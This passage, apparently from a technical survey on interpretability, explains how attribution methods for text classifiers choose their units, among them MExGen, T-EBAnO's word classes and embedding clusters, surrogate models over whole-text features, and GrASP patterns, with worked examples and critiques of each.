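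2. Compute an attribution for each unit by removing units and scoring the altered texts.
3. Split the units with the highest attributions into smaller ones, such as phrases or words, and keep the others whole.
4. Compute attributions again for this mixture of large and small units.
5. Stop, or repeat from step 3.

In a document of 20 sentences with 20 words each, scoring every word by removing one at a time requires 400 altered texts. Scoring every sentence the same way requires 20. If the program then splits only the highest-scoring sentence into words, the second round has 39 units to score (19 sentences and 20 words), for a total of 59 altered texts instead of 400.

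MExGen also limits computation by using three methods whose number of altered texts grows in proportion to the number of units. The first is leave-one-out. The second, L-SHAP, averages a unit's effect over the presence and absence of its near neighbours only. The third, C-LIME, is a version of LIME with two limits. It uses about five or ten altered texts per unit, whereas LIME by default uses thousands regardless of length. It also removes only a few units at once, whereas LIME removes a random number, from one to all of them, so on average about half the text is missing. The five words missing in Rychener and colleagues' detection test were mild damage by comparison.

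Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed MExGen for language models that write text, so they needed a way to turn an answer into a number. If the model reveals its probabilities, they average the log probability of each token in the original answer:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x\big)$$

where $x$ is the altered input and $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ is the original answer. When the answer is a single class label, $\ell = 1$ and this becomes the log probability of the predicted class, so the method applies to classifiers too. If a model returns only text, MExGen measures how similar its new answer is to the original one. In an illustration about where Beyoncé was born, the original answer is "She was born and raised in Houston". Removing "and raised" changes it to "She was born in Houston", and the similarity score falls from 1.0 to 0.4 although the second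 answer is also correct.

An earlier version of the work, by Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), compares MExGen with HEDGE. MExGen takes its boundaries from the document's layout and a parser instead of testing every possible cut. This takes much less computation for long texts, but the units may separate words that the model combines. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that MExGen was more faithful than existing methods for summaries and question answering. One of those methods was an adaptation of LIME that used the same units as MExGen, so that comparison tests the scoring procedure and not whether splitting only the top units finds the right words.

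Coarse-to-fine methods can miss important words inside passages that did not have the highest scores, an objection that Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) raise against MExGen in *CafGa*. This can happen when effects cancel out. Suppose a long review includes "The acting is superb, but the plot is unbearable", and the first half raises the classifier's score by 0.5 while the second half lowers it by 0.5. The sentence gets an importance score of zero, so the method does not split it, and the reader does not see that it contains two of the strongest opinions in the review. Redundancy can cause the same problem under leave-one-out, because removing one of two sentences that make the same point may not change the classifier's score.

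Refinement also brings back the problem of unnatural text. Rychener and colleagues had already considered finding the important sentences first and then the important words within them, but noted that this addresses the number of combinations and not the distribution shift. However, only the sentences that the method splits become unnatural.

CafGa, a tool by Boyle and colleagues, starts with words, sentences or paragraphs and lets the user make any phrase a separate unit. In their main example, GPT-4o-mini was asked whether a restaurant suited a customer, and answered no. When the units were sentences, the highest scores went to one about the restaurant's only dish, steak tartare, and one about the customer's dislike of raw meat. The user wanted to know whether the model had used the fact that there was no other dish, and separated "specialize in steak tartare" from "signature and only dish".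 Both phrases had high scores, and a fidelity measure based on removing and restoring units rose from 0.77 to 0.96. CafGa takes time and many calls to the model, because it requests ten answers for every altered text to estimate the probability of a "no". Four experts who compared the results usually preferred the explanations with user-chosen units to MExGen's, though this doesn't show that they understood the model better.

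### Sentences and paragraphs in prompts

A large language model acts as a classifier when it is prompted to choose from a fixed list of answers. Prompts are often long and each call to the model costs money, so recent attribution methods commonly use sentences as units from the start. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) splits the supplied text at line breaks and then into sentences before explaining the output of three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences and uses at most 1,000 altered prompts. That is 3 per cent of the possible combinations for 15 sentences and 0.006 per cent for 24, so using sentences no longer makes it possible to test nearly every combination. However, 1,000 altered prompts still provide at least 40 per coefficient,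 compared with about two for a regression on 500 separate words.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses MExGen to compare sentences with smaller units in explanations of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered a question about a passage, and GPT-5-mini then had to predict its answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. Naming the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points, while naming the most influential token changed it by −1.1 to +0.6 points. A sentence contains much more information than a token, which partly explains the gap. The amount of information isn't the whole explanation, because giving the top sentence together with its top tokens raised the share by only 8.1 to 8.9 points, less than giving the sentence alone.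 The test also used questions with free-form answers and an AI judge, so its results may not hold for people predicting a classifier's labels.

Models that reason in writing before they answer are also harder to explain, because the final label may depend on the prompt only through sentences that the model wrote itself. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace this indirect influence between sentences rather than tokens to reduce computation. For each generated sentence, their method scales the attributions of everything before it to add up to 1, then passes the influence backwards. Suppose a label takes 0.2 of its influence from the first sentence of the prompt and 0.8 from a sentence of reasoning, which in turn depends entirely on the second sentence of the prompt. A method that counts only direct influence would report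 only the first sentence of the prompt, while theirs gives 0.2 to the first and 0.8 to the second. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, it made explanations more faithful by up to 40 per cent on average. It sets negative attributions to zero to keep the calculation stable, so it cannot show that a sentence counted against the label.

Paragraphs are a natural unit for the long instructions that developers give a model before a user's first message. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses features computed inside the model to measure each paragraph's share of the attribution to such instructions. A long paragraph could have a large share simply because it has more features to add up, so the method subtracts the share that the same paragraph gets when the user makes a neutral request. For a question such as "What's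 your name and who created you?", one paragraph contains the relevant instruction. In every case tested, the relevant paragraph's share was higher for the targeted question than for the neutral request.

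## Groups of words chosen by a tagger or a dictionary

Tokens, sentences and most phrases are runs of adjacent text, but a unit of explanation can also group words from anywhere in a text that share a property, such as being adjectives, naming people or appearing in a list of sentiment words. These groups help answer questions about kinds of evidence, such as whether a film review classifier relies on opinion words or actors' names. A program can delete a whole group and rerun the classifier, which it can't do with a property such as average sentence length.

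*Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations* (Ventura and colleagues, 2022) describes T-EBAnO, a program that explains a classifier's decision using word classes, sentences and clusters of words that the classifier gives similar vectors. The paper tests it on BERT, a smaller relative called ALBERT and two older kinds of network.

### From word classes to a score

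A part-of-speech tagger labels each word with its class. It uses the surrounding words, so it can label "like" as a verb in one sentence and a preposition in another. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), a survey, calls nouns, adjectives, verbs and adverbs more informative than other classes. T-EBAnO puts each of these four classes in its own group and all remaining words in a fifth.

Which words fall into each group depends on the tagger's list of tags. Penn Treebank tags are specific to English, while universal tags are meant to work across languages. In a sentence like the example review, the universal scheme labels "is" as an auxiliary and "not" as a particle, so both words can end up in the fifth group.

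| Group | Penn Treebank tags | Universal tags |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | film, ending | film, ending |
| Verbs | is, is | none |
| Adjectives | bad, unwatchable | bad, unwatchable |
| Adverbs | not | none |
| Others | The, but, the | The, is, not, but, the, is |

Deleting the adverbs tests the negation by itself under Penn tags, but universal tags group "not" with five other words, so an explanation would report their combined effect under "others".

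Once it has the groups, T-EBAnO works as follows:

1. Delete every word in one group and keep the remaining words in order.
2. Rerun the classifier on what is left.
3. Compare the probability of the original label before and after the deletion.
4. Repeat for each of the other groups, then for each pair of groups.

The comparison in step 3 uses a measure called nPIR, for normalized Perturbation Influence Relation. Let $p_o$ be the label's probability for the original text and $p_f$ its probability after the deletion of group $f$. Then

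$$x = (p_o - p_f)\left(\frac{p_o}{p_f} + \frac{p_f}{p_o}\right), \qquad \text{nPIR} = \frac{x}{1+|x|}$$

The first bracket is the drop in probability. The second makes the score larger when the probability changes by a large factor. The last step maps their product to the range from −1 to 1, where a positive value means the group supported the label. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the drop is 0.98 and the second bracket is 99 + 0.01. Their product is about 97.03, and 97.03/98.03 is about 0.99. Swapping the two probabilities would give −0.99.

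Ventura and colleagues call a group highly influential if its nPIR is at least 0.5. For a classifier with two labels, this is not the same as changing the label:

| Probability before | Probability after | nPIR | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.15 | no |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.51 | no |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | yes |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | yes |

### When two sentences say the same thing

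Ventura and colleagues illustrate the method with the review "This film was very awful. I have never seen such a bad movie." BERT labelled it negative with a probability of 0.99. Deleting the adjectives, "awful" and "bad", changed the label to positive and gave an nPIR of 0.998. Deleting the sentence "This film was very awful" gave an nPIR of 0.000.

That sentence scores zero because the other sentence is also negative about the film, so the label stays negative when only one is deleted, as in the earlier example of a review where either sentence was enough for a negative label. The zero therefore doesn't mean that BERT made no use of the sentence. The adjectives get a high score because they include one word from each sentence, so deleting them removes both negative judgments.

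Testing pairs of units can reveal this kind of redundancy, but it can miss redundancy among three or more units. This review has only two sentences, so the only pair is the entire text. In a longer review where three sentences each suffice for the label, deleting any two of them would leave the third, so every sentence and every pair would score zero.

The adjectives' score also needs some caution. An nPIR of 0.998 means that the probability of "negative" fell to roughly 0.002, so BERT classified "This film was very. I have never seen such a movie." as positive with a probability close to 1. No opinion word remains in that text, though a person might take its second half as praise. The result shows that the negative label depended on the adjectives, but the size of the drop also reflects how BERT classifies the remaining words.

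### Clusters of the classifier's own word vectors

Word classes come from grammar, and a classifier may not treat the words in a class alike. T-EBAnO therefore also groups words by the vectors that the network computes for them. For BERT, the procedure is:

1. Take each subword token's vectors from the last four layers and add them up.
2. Average the results over the pieces of each word, so that every word has one vector.
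3. Shorten the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they differ most.
4. Divide the words into $K$ clusters with K-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each word to the nearest of $K$ centres and moves each centre to the average of its words.
5. Delete each cluster in turn and compute its nPIR.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every $K$ from 2 up to $\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of words.

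The program then chooses one cluster to show, using a score that rewards influence and small size:

$$\text{FIS} = \max\!\left(0.6 \times \text{nPIR} + 0.4\left(1 - \frac{\text{words in the cluster}}{n}\right),\ 0\right)$$

For the nine-word text "Yesterday I saw a movie that positively surprised me", $K$ can be 2 or 3. The best cluster for $K = 2$ has three words and an nPIR of 0.990, which gives a score of 0.861. The best cluster for $K = 3$ has two words and an nPIR of 0.999, which gives a score of 0.911, so the program shows the two-word cluster.

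Words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a cluster can collect repeated evidence from different sentences. In the review of the awful film, the chosen cluster was "was", "awful", "bad" and "movie". Its nPIR was 0.984, slightly below the 0.998 for the adjectives alone, so "was" and "movie" added nothing to its influence.

Irrelevant members like these distort the results when T-EBAnO summarizes many explanations. To find the words that matter most for a label, it takes the most influential cluster in each text and assigns the cluster's full nPIR to every word in it. It then adds up each word's values and divides by the number of texts with that label. For positive film reviews, "film" scored highest at 0.60, far above "good" at 0.21 and "great" at 0.20. A frequent word can score high just by sharing clusters with opinion words. Subtracting the score for negative reviews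 lowers "film" to 0.35 (0.60 − 0.25), still about twice the corresponding figure for "great".

Clusters can still reveal faults that word classes hide. BERT labelled one long, mostly favourable review negative, and the cluster that T-EBAnO selected contained only the word "there", which occurred twice. Deleting both occurrences changed the label to positive. Grouping by word class would have put "there" in a large group with other words.

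### How often each kind of group explains a label

Ventura and colleagues ran T-EBAnO on 400 IMDB film reviews, using a BERT classifier that was 86 per cent accurate. They counted the reviews for which each method found at least one highly influential group. The last two columns below show their results. The middle columns are calculated for a review of 224 words and ten sentences that contains all five word classes.

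| Unit | Single groups tried | Average share of the text | Reviews explained, single groups | Reviews explained, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word classes | 5 | 20% | 33% | 70% |
| Sentences | 10 | 10% | 22% | 30% |
| Embedding clusters | 119 | 12% | 75% | 86% |

Clusters did best by a wide margin, but there were many more of them to try. Suppose any group of words had a 2 per cent chance of being highly influential by luck. If these chances were independent, five groups would produce at least one success in 10 per cent of reviews, and 119 groups would do so in 91 per cent. Clusters of the same text overlap, so their chances are not independent and the advantage of having more groups is smaller than this. Some clusters are also large, since with $K = 2$ one cluster must contain at least half the words.

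Pairing word classes probably improves results partly because a pair contains more text. Five groups that cover the whole text form ten pairs, and the average pair contains 40 per cent of the words, whatever the sizes of the groups. In a ten-sentence review, a pair of sentences averages 20 per cent. Ventura and colleagues suggest that a pair such as adjectives and nouns can capture an idea like "bad film" that neither class holds alone. This may be true, but the effect can't be separated from that of deleting twice as much text using their percentages.

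In a master's thesis from the same university, *An innovative methodology to experimentally compare explainable AI solutions*, Sinapi (2021) applied T-EBAnO, LIME and SHAP to a BERT classifier on 100 IMDB reviews and reported how much text each explanation highlighted. The median share was about 24 per cent for T-EBAnO's word classes, its sentences and LIME, 14 per cent for T-EBAnO's clusters and 9 per cent for SHAP. The share varied widely between reviews, with the highlighted word class covering 4.6 per cent of one review and 43.7 per cent of another. For one review, the sentence explanation covered the entire text, so removing it meant deleting the whole review.

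Deleting the words highlighted with clusters changed the prediction almost completely in 68 reviews, compared with about 40 for word classes, LIME or SHAP. Word classes did about as well as LIME, which highlighted a similar amount of text, and SHAP, which highlighted much less. One would expect this if a word class contains a few decisive words and many that make no difference.

Random groups provide a better check on the effect of size. Ventura and colleagues deleted random groups ranging from one word to 80 per cent of a text, and the average nPIR was 0.1 on IMDB reviews and 0.07 on news articles. These deletions usually changed BERT's predictions little, so size alone doesn't explain most of the successes. Some random groups still scored highly, as Ventura and colleagues expected given how many they tried. They then compared the sizes of the clusters and random groups that had an nPIR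 of at least 0.9. On IMDB, three quarters of these clusters covered less than 35 per cent of the text, while three quarters of the random groups covered less than 55 per cent. They didn't make this comparison for word classes, which need it more because nothing limits their size.

*What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* (2026) shows how to build a closer control, although it studies word embeddings rather than explanations. It trains embeddings on Wikipedia text from which a program has deleted whole word classes. To test the value of adjectives, it compares a corpus of nouns and adjectives with one in which an equal number of random words from the same lines replace the adjectives. An explanation could likewise report a word class's nPIR next to the average for random groups of the same size in the same text.

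Ventura and colleagues also compared clusters with LIME and SHAP on IMDB reviews, using a new BERT classifier and deleting an average of a fifth of the words with each method. The label's probability fell by an average of 71 per cent with clusters, 59 per cent with SHAP and 48 per cent with LIME. But T-EBAnO had chosen each cluster by nearly the same test, deleting many candidates and measuring the drop. T-EBAnO was also faster, taking 38 seconds per review against 304 for LIME and 484 for SHAP.

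### Labels that need no evidence

The results depend heavily on which label the classifier predicted. Ventura and colleagues explained an LSTM that labelled 2,250 online comments as toxic or clean. With pairs included, they found a highly influential group for these shares of the comments:

| Unit | Toxic | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Word classes | 98% | 8% |
| Sentences | 76% | 2% |
| Embedding clusters | 98% | 12% |

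A comment is toxic because it contains certain words, and deleting all its nouns and adjectives usually removes them. No particular words make a comment clean, so a clean comment normally stays clean after a deletion. Deleting a large group of words therefore easily changes a label that depends on the presence of something, but hardly ever changes the label that a classifier gives by default. For toxic comments, grouping words by class or by cluster made no difference to the count, so a success rate of 98 per cent is little evidence that the units were well chosen.

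Anyone using such groups can find the default label by running the classifier on an empty text and on a few texts reduced to words like "the" and "of". If deleting the adjectives moves a prediction towards that label, a control that deletes random words instead is especially important.

### Effects that cancel inside a group

Strong effects in opposite directions can cancel within a word class, just as they can within a sentence. Ventura and colleagues give several results for a negative review of a Barbara Stanwyck comedy, which BERT labelled correctly:

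| Deleted words | nPIR |
|---|---|
| All adjectives | 0.003 |
| All verbs | 0.137 |
| All adjectives and verbs | 0.915 |
| One sentence of 18 words | 0.638 |
| One embedding cluster | 0.899 |

BERT may have used the adjectives in this review even though their score suggests it didn't, because some may have counted for the negative label and others against it. For example, "great" describes a character's cooking, and "funny" follows "NOT". Deleting all the verbs had much less effect than deleting the sentence that changed the label, even though it removed more text, including that sentence's verbs "lies" and "trivialized". Deleting more text doesn't necessarily remove more of the evidence for a label, because it also removes evidence against it.

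Ventura and colleagues take the high score for adjectives and verbs together as a sign of robustness, since the label changed only when the deletion radically altered the review's meaning. But the score is little help in identifying which words mattered, because a review without adjectives or verbs has lost most of its content.

Group scores can also lead people to make unsupported claims about particular words. In another example from Ventura and colleagues, the LSTM labelled a comment toxic that mentions "a black man", "a woman", "a racist" and "a fool". Deleting all nouns and adjectives gave an nPIR of 0.839. They conclude that the combination "black man", rather than "black" alone, makes the comment toxic. The test can't support this, because the deletion also removed "racist", "fool" and other words that could explain the label. Testing the claim would require deleting "black" alone,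 "man" alone and then both, with the rest of the comment left in place each time.

### Tagging errors, names and word lists

Most taggers are trained on edited text such as news articles, and they make more mistakes on text with spelling errors, slang or missing capitals. If a tagger labels "unwatchable" as a noun in the example review, the adjective group contains only "bad". Deleting that word leaves "The film is not, but the ending is unwatchable", and adjectives could appear to hardly matter. A reader who sees only the group's name cannot notice the error, so an explanation should always list the words in the group.

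Even when the tags are correct, a group can contain words that readers don't expect. Ventura and colleagues argue that a good sentiment classifier should rely mainly on adjectives. For the favourable review that BERT got wrong, the adjectives had an nPIR of 0.884, but they included "many", "other" and "big", which express no clear opinion. "Boring" and "disappointing" can be tagged as verbs or adjectives, depending on the sentence and the tagger, and verbs such as "love" and nouns such as "masterpiece" also express opinions. *The Text Classification Pipeline* cites a sentiment study that kept only verbs, adverbs and nouns from its texts, discarding adjectives.

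A named-entity recogniser finds names and labels each with a type. Grouping names helps test for a common fault, in which a classifier learns who is mentioned instead of what a text says about them. T-EBAnO's clusters revealed several cases. One politician's surname was among the most influential words for the toxic label, with a total of 0.28, just below "stupid" at 0.31. A news classifier had learned to associate the name Reuters with business. Deleting all names from a text would test directly for such associations, but it would also leave verbs without subjects.

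The recogniser's list of types determines which names belong to the group. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes an assistant whose detector matches names to entries in online databases and keeps only people, places and organisations. A group built this way would leave out film titles, which may matter a great deal in film reviews. The assistant sizes names on the display by how often they occur, and does not delete them. Frequency is not evidence of influence, since a name can appear ten times without affecting the classifier's output.

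A dictionary is simpler than a tagger because a program just looks up each word in a list, such as one of negative words. It gives the same result every time, and anyone can inspect it. But it ignores context, so "funny" counts as positive even after "not". It also misses words that its compilers left out, so a list with "bad" but not "unwatchable" would produce the same group as the tagging error above. Lists are most useful for testing a specific suspicion. If a classifier keeps its label after a program deletes every word on a long list of sentiment words, it is either using other evidence or giving its default label. Positive and negative words should form separate groups, since their effects would otherwise cancel out.

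### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Deleting a word class damages grammar throughout a text, so Ventura and colleagues also tried replacing words with their antonyms. In the review of the awful film, "awful" became "nice" and "bad" became "good", with an nPIR of 0.999. For the verbs, the program replaced "was" with "differ" and "have" with "lack", which produced nonsense and an nPIR of 0.000. Ventura and colleagues point out that many words have no antonym, that others have several, and that opposites make little sense for labels such as "sport" and "business". They used deletion in all their main experiments.

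Replacing a word with its antonym also measures something different from deleting it. Suppose a classifier only adds up word scores, with −2 for "bad" and +2 for "good". Deleting "bad" raises the total by 2, while replacing it with "good" raises it by 4, half of which comes from the new word. An antonym test shows whether the classifier responds to the opposite opinion, but it overstates how much the original word contributed.

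*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) introduces ConceptX, which looks up content words in ConceptNet, a database of links between everyday concepts, and selects those with many links. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes a neutral replacement for each selected word. ConceptX then replaces different combinations of words and estimates each word's contribution with a sampling version of the Shapley calculation. It was designed to explain written responses, so it measures how similar the new response is to a target text. For a classifier, it could measure the probability of the label instead.

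Neutral replacements keep sentences grammatical and are closer to deletion than antonyms are, but they make the explanation depend on the neutral words GPT-4o-mini generates. Replacing "awful" with "long", for example, would still leave a mild criticism. The database also restricts the explanation, because a word that ConceptX doesn't select stays in every altered text and can't receive an attribution. A method limited to content words would normally leave out "not", which is a function word, so negation would never appear in the explanation.

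### Categories the classifier may not use

A high score for adjectives doesn't show that a classifier has an internal category of adjectives. It may respond to "awful" and "bad" but ignore "many" and "previous". *Learning Coherent Representations* (2026) gives some reason to expect finer divisions among adjectives. Its method trains word embeddings to have features that are easier to interpret, and several of these features respond to different kinds of adjective. The top words for one include "major", "important" and "famous", for another "previous", "early" and "subsequent", and for a third "good", "serious" and "difficult". The language model Claude judged which features were pure enough to list. These embeddings don't come from a text classifier, so they show only that a network can learn from text to separate kinds of adjective.

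The score correctly measures the effect of removing the adjectives, whether or not the classifier represents them as a class. But it is not a sound basis for predicting how the classifier will treat the adjectives in another text. Deleting the opinion words and the remaining adjectives separately would show whether the effect comes from the whole class. Embedding clusters avoid the problem because they group words by the classifier's own vectors, but they have no names. In the Stanwyck review, the influential cluster contained words from several classes and sentences, and Ventura and colleagues call it "an apparently random pool of words".

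## Counts, statistics and patterns computed over a text

A program can delete all the adjectives from a review, but it cannot delete the review's length, its readability or its rate of adjectives. Every text has some value for each of these features, and almost any edit changes several of them at once. This is what happens to the example review when it loses its last word:

| Feature | Full review | Without "unwatchable" |
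|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 10 | 9 |
| Average word length in letters | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Adjectives per 100 words | 20 | 11 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 78 | 104 |

The last row is a readability score, in which higher means easier:

$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

If the classifier's score rises after the deletion, the cause could be any of these four changes or the loss of the word itself.

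Some features also depend on an outside source. Average concreteness is the mean of ratings that people gave to individual words, so it covers only the words on the rating list. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a dictionary program that sorts words into categories such as negative emotion or self-reference, and gives each category's share of the words in a text. A word's tf-idf weight depends on a whole collection of texts. If the word occurs $\text{tf}$ times in a text, and $n$ of the collection's $N$ texts contain it, a common version of the weight is

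$$\text{tf} \times \ln\frac{N}{n}$$

In a collection of 10,000 reviews, one occurrence of "unwatchable" would have a weight of 6.9 if ten reviews contain the word, and one occurrence of "film" would have a weight of 0.5 if 6,000 do. Adding reviews to the collection changes these weights but not the score an existing classifier would give the text.

### Fitting a surrogate to the classifier's outputs

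Features like these can enter an explanation through a surrogate model fitted to many different texts, instead of to altered copies of one text as in LIME:

1. Collect texts of the kind that the classifier handles, and record its score for each.
2. Compute the features of every text.
3. Set aside some of the texts, for example a fifth.
4. On the remaining texts, fit a simple model that predicts the classifier's scores from the features. The target is the classifier's output, not the correct label.
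5. Measure the surrogate's fidelity, which is how closely it matches the classifier on the texts set aside.
6. Interpret the surrogate's coefficients or feature importances only if its fidelity is high.

This procedure leaves the texts as people wrote them, so it avoids the out-of-distribution texts that removal creates. However, it can't separate features that always rise and fall together in the collection.

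When the classifier's output is a number, the usual measure of fidelity is $R^2$. Let the classifier give text $i$ the score $f_i$, with an average of $\bar f$ over all the texts, and let $g_i$ be the surrogate's prediction of that score. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2}$$

$R^2$ is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always predicting the average. Even an $R^2$ of 0.81 leaves a typical error of $\sqrt{0.19}$, or 44 per cent, of the standard deviation of the classifier's scores.

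When the output is a label, fidelity is often the share of texts to which the surrogate and the classifier give the same label. This can be misleading when one label is rare. In *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) used a collection of newsgroup posts, about 4 per cent of which concerned atheism. If a classifier finds atheism at that rate, a surrogate that always answers "no" agrees with it about 96 per cent of the time. Ramon and colleagues therefore also computed an F1 score for the rare label, treating the classifier's labels as correct, and on this measure the same surrogate would score zero.

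They used these measures to compare short sets of rules, with at most five conditions per rule. Some rules referred to single words or behaviours, such as liking a Facebook page, while others referred to groups of related words or behaviours and used each group's share of the total as the feature. The rules over groups matched the classifiers more closely. A likely reason is that rules about a few particular words seldom applied, since an average tweet in one dataset contained only about nine of the 5,183 words in the vocabulary. Only two of the nine datasets were text, and the classifiers were logistic regressions and random forests, so the result may not carry over to neural text classifiers.

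### A classifier that depends on document length

The tutorial for eli5's *TextExplainer*, a tool in an open-source Python library, includes a surrogate that fails because its features can't express the classifier's rule. The tool follows LIME's approach, with 5,000 copies that lack some of the words and a logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs as the surrogate. It checks fidelity on copies that it did not use for fitting, and gives more weight to copies close to the original. One score is accuracy, the share of copies for which the two models give the same label. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the classifier's probability $p_k$ for each class with the surrogate's probability $q_k$ and is 0 for a perfect match:

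$$\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The example uses an artificial classifier that labels a text "medicine" if it has an odd number of characters or contains "medication", and "atheism" otherwise. For a post about kidney stones, the surrogate identified "medication" but missed the rule about length. Its accuracy was 0.79 and its KL divergence was 0.33.

Both scores are about what one would expect from a surrogate that captures half the rule. While "medication" is present, the label never changes. Once it is gone, removing any other word with an odd number of letters flips the label, in a direction that depends on which words are already missing. Adding up word scores can't reproduce this, so the surrogate does no better than chance on copies without "medication". If those copies make up 42 per cent of the total weight, its accuracy would be about 0.58 + 0.21 = 0.79. Predicting a probability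 of 50 per cent for each of them gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, so the average over all copies would be about 0.29.

The tutorial then adds two features to the surrogate, one for an odd number of characters and one for an even number, and fits it again using the same post without its final character. Accuracy rises to 1.0 and the divergence falls to 0.025. In the new explanation, the even length counts against "medicine" with a contribution of −3.0, while the words contribute +8.6. This repair was possible only because someone already suspected that length mattered.

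Length in words would behave differently from an odd or even count. Suppose a classifier adds a constant $\lambda$ to its score for every word in the text. With $z_i$ showing whether word $i$ is present, a surrogate that has both word switches and a length feature computes

$$\sum_i \phi_i z_i + \lambda \sum_i z_i = \sum_i (\phi_i + \lambda)\, z_i$$

The right-hand side depends only on the switches, so a surrogate without the length feature fits equally well and spreads the effect of length over all the words. A reader would see a hundred small attributions instead of one large effect of length, and the fidelity score would not reveal the problem.

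High scores can also come from altered texts that are too much alike. The tutorial tests a classifier that uses strings of four or five characters. A surrogate based on whole words had an accuracy of 0.92 and a divergence of 0.020, even though the classifier does not work with words. When the tool changed at most three characters per copy, accuracy rose to 0.999 because nearly every copy kept its original label. However, the divergence was 0.71, so the surrogate matched the classifier's probabilities poorly. Fidelity reports should therefore state how the texts varied and how well a constant prediction would have done.

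### Sixty-one features of a school essay

Essay scoring is a natural use for whole-text features because teachers already describe writing in terms of vocabulary, sentence structure and organisation. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, trained DeBERTa, a model of about BERT's size, to score pupils' answers to three writing prompts, with about 12,700 answers per prompt. Separate models scored "Expression" and "Conventions" (grammar, punctuation and usage), which made six models. They then tried to reproduce each model's scores from 61 features, and compared four ways of doing so before interpreting any of them:

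| What the surrogate received | R² across the six models | Texts used to measure R² |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of six groups defined in advance | 0.33–0.57 | those used for fitting |
| Averages of clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 | those used for fitting |
| Up to eight statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 | those used for fitting |
| All 61 features, in a random forest | 0.81–0.95 | texts set aside |

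The random forest did best even though it faced the harder test. Its lead could come from using individual features instead of groups, or from its ability to represent thresholds and interactions, which the other three surrogates lacked because they were linear. A linear model with all 61 features would have separated the two explanations. The clusters may also have been flawed, because the clustering grouped features that were strongly correlated in either direction and the surrogate then used their plain average. Two features that move in opposite directions would largely cancel out in that average unless the program reversed one of them, and Hemenway and Wolfe do not mention doing this.

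They are unusually open about what the features measure. The program calculates "average word frequency" from average word length, not from how common the words are. A word counts as "sophisticated" if it is on a list or has more than eight letters, as "unwatchable" does. "Evidence strength" combines the rate of certain marker words with a "completeness" score that reaches its maximum at five sentences. From the names alone, a reader could conclude that DeBERTa favors well-supported arguments, when the surrogate responded to a few stock words and the number of sentences.

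Hemenway and Wolfe ranked the features by their mean absolute Shapley value for the random forest over the test essays. The Expression and Conventions models shared 75 to 90 per cent of their top 20 features. Vocabulary and conceptual indicators mattered more for Expression, and indicators of sentence structure more for Conventions. Features that one researcher had matched to the scoring guide accounted for 90 to 95 per cent of the importance among the top 15 for Expression, but only 12 to 18 per cent for Conventions.

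The figure for Conventions has at least two possible explanations. DeBERTa may give marks for complex sentences instead of correct ones, or it may detect errors that the 61 features barely measure, since the grammar check covers only some cases of subject–verb agreement. The random forest's high fidelity is compatible with both, because pupils who make few errors may also write more complex sentences, and the forest could then predict the scores from sentence structure.

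### Patterns that mix words with tags

A list of counts ignores word order. GrASP, an algorithm from Shnarch, Levy and colleagues (2017), in *GrASP*, finds short ordered patterns whose elements can be words, word classes, types of name, sentiment labels or hypernyms. A hypernym is a broader term, such as "express" for "argue", "suggest" and "state". The algorithm takes two sets of texts and looks for patterns that distinguish them:

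1. Label every word with all its attributes.
2. Discard attributes that occur in fewer than 0.5 per cent of the texts.
3. Rank the rest by information gain and keep the best 100, skipping any that largely duplicate one already chosen.
4. Extend each pattern, either by adding another element after it or by adding a second attribute to its last element.
5. Keep the best 100 patterns, again without near-duplicates, and repeat step 4 until patterns reach five elements.

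A text matches a pattern if all the elements occur in order within a window of ten words, with gaps allowed. Information gain is the reduction in uncertainty about which set a text belongs to, once one knows whether it matches:

$$\text{IG} = H(Y) - \sum_{m \in \{0,1\}} P(m)\, H(Y \mid m), \qquad H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$$

Suppose there are 100 spam messages and 100 ordinary ones. A pattern that matches 40 spam messages and five ordinary ones has a gain of 0.14 bits. A word that occurs in five spam messages and no ordinary ones has a gain of only 0.03 bits. The criterion therefore favours broad patterns over rare ones, even when the rare ones occur in only one class.

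Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues (2021) released an open-source version in *GrASP* and applied it to text-message spam. One pattern is a word with positive sentiment, then a determiner such as "a" or "the", then a proper noun. It matches "awarded a SiPix" in one message and "WIN a FREE Bluetooth" in another, though the two share few words. The library can also translate patterns into plain English for readers who don't know the tags.

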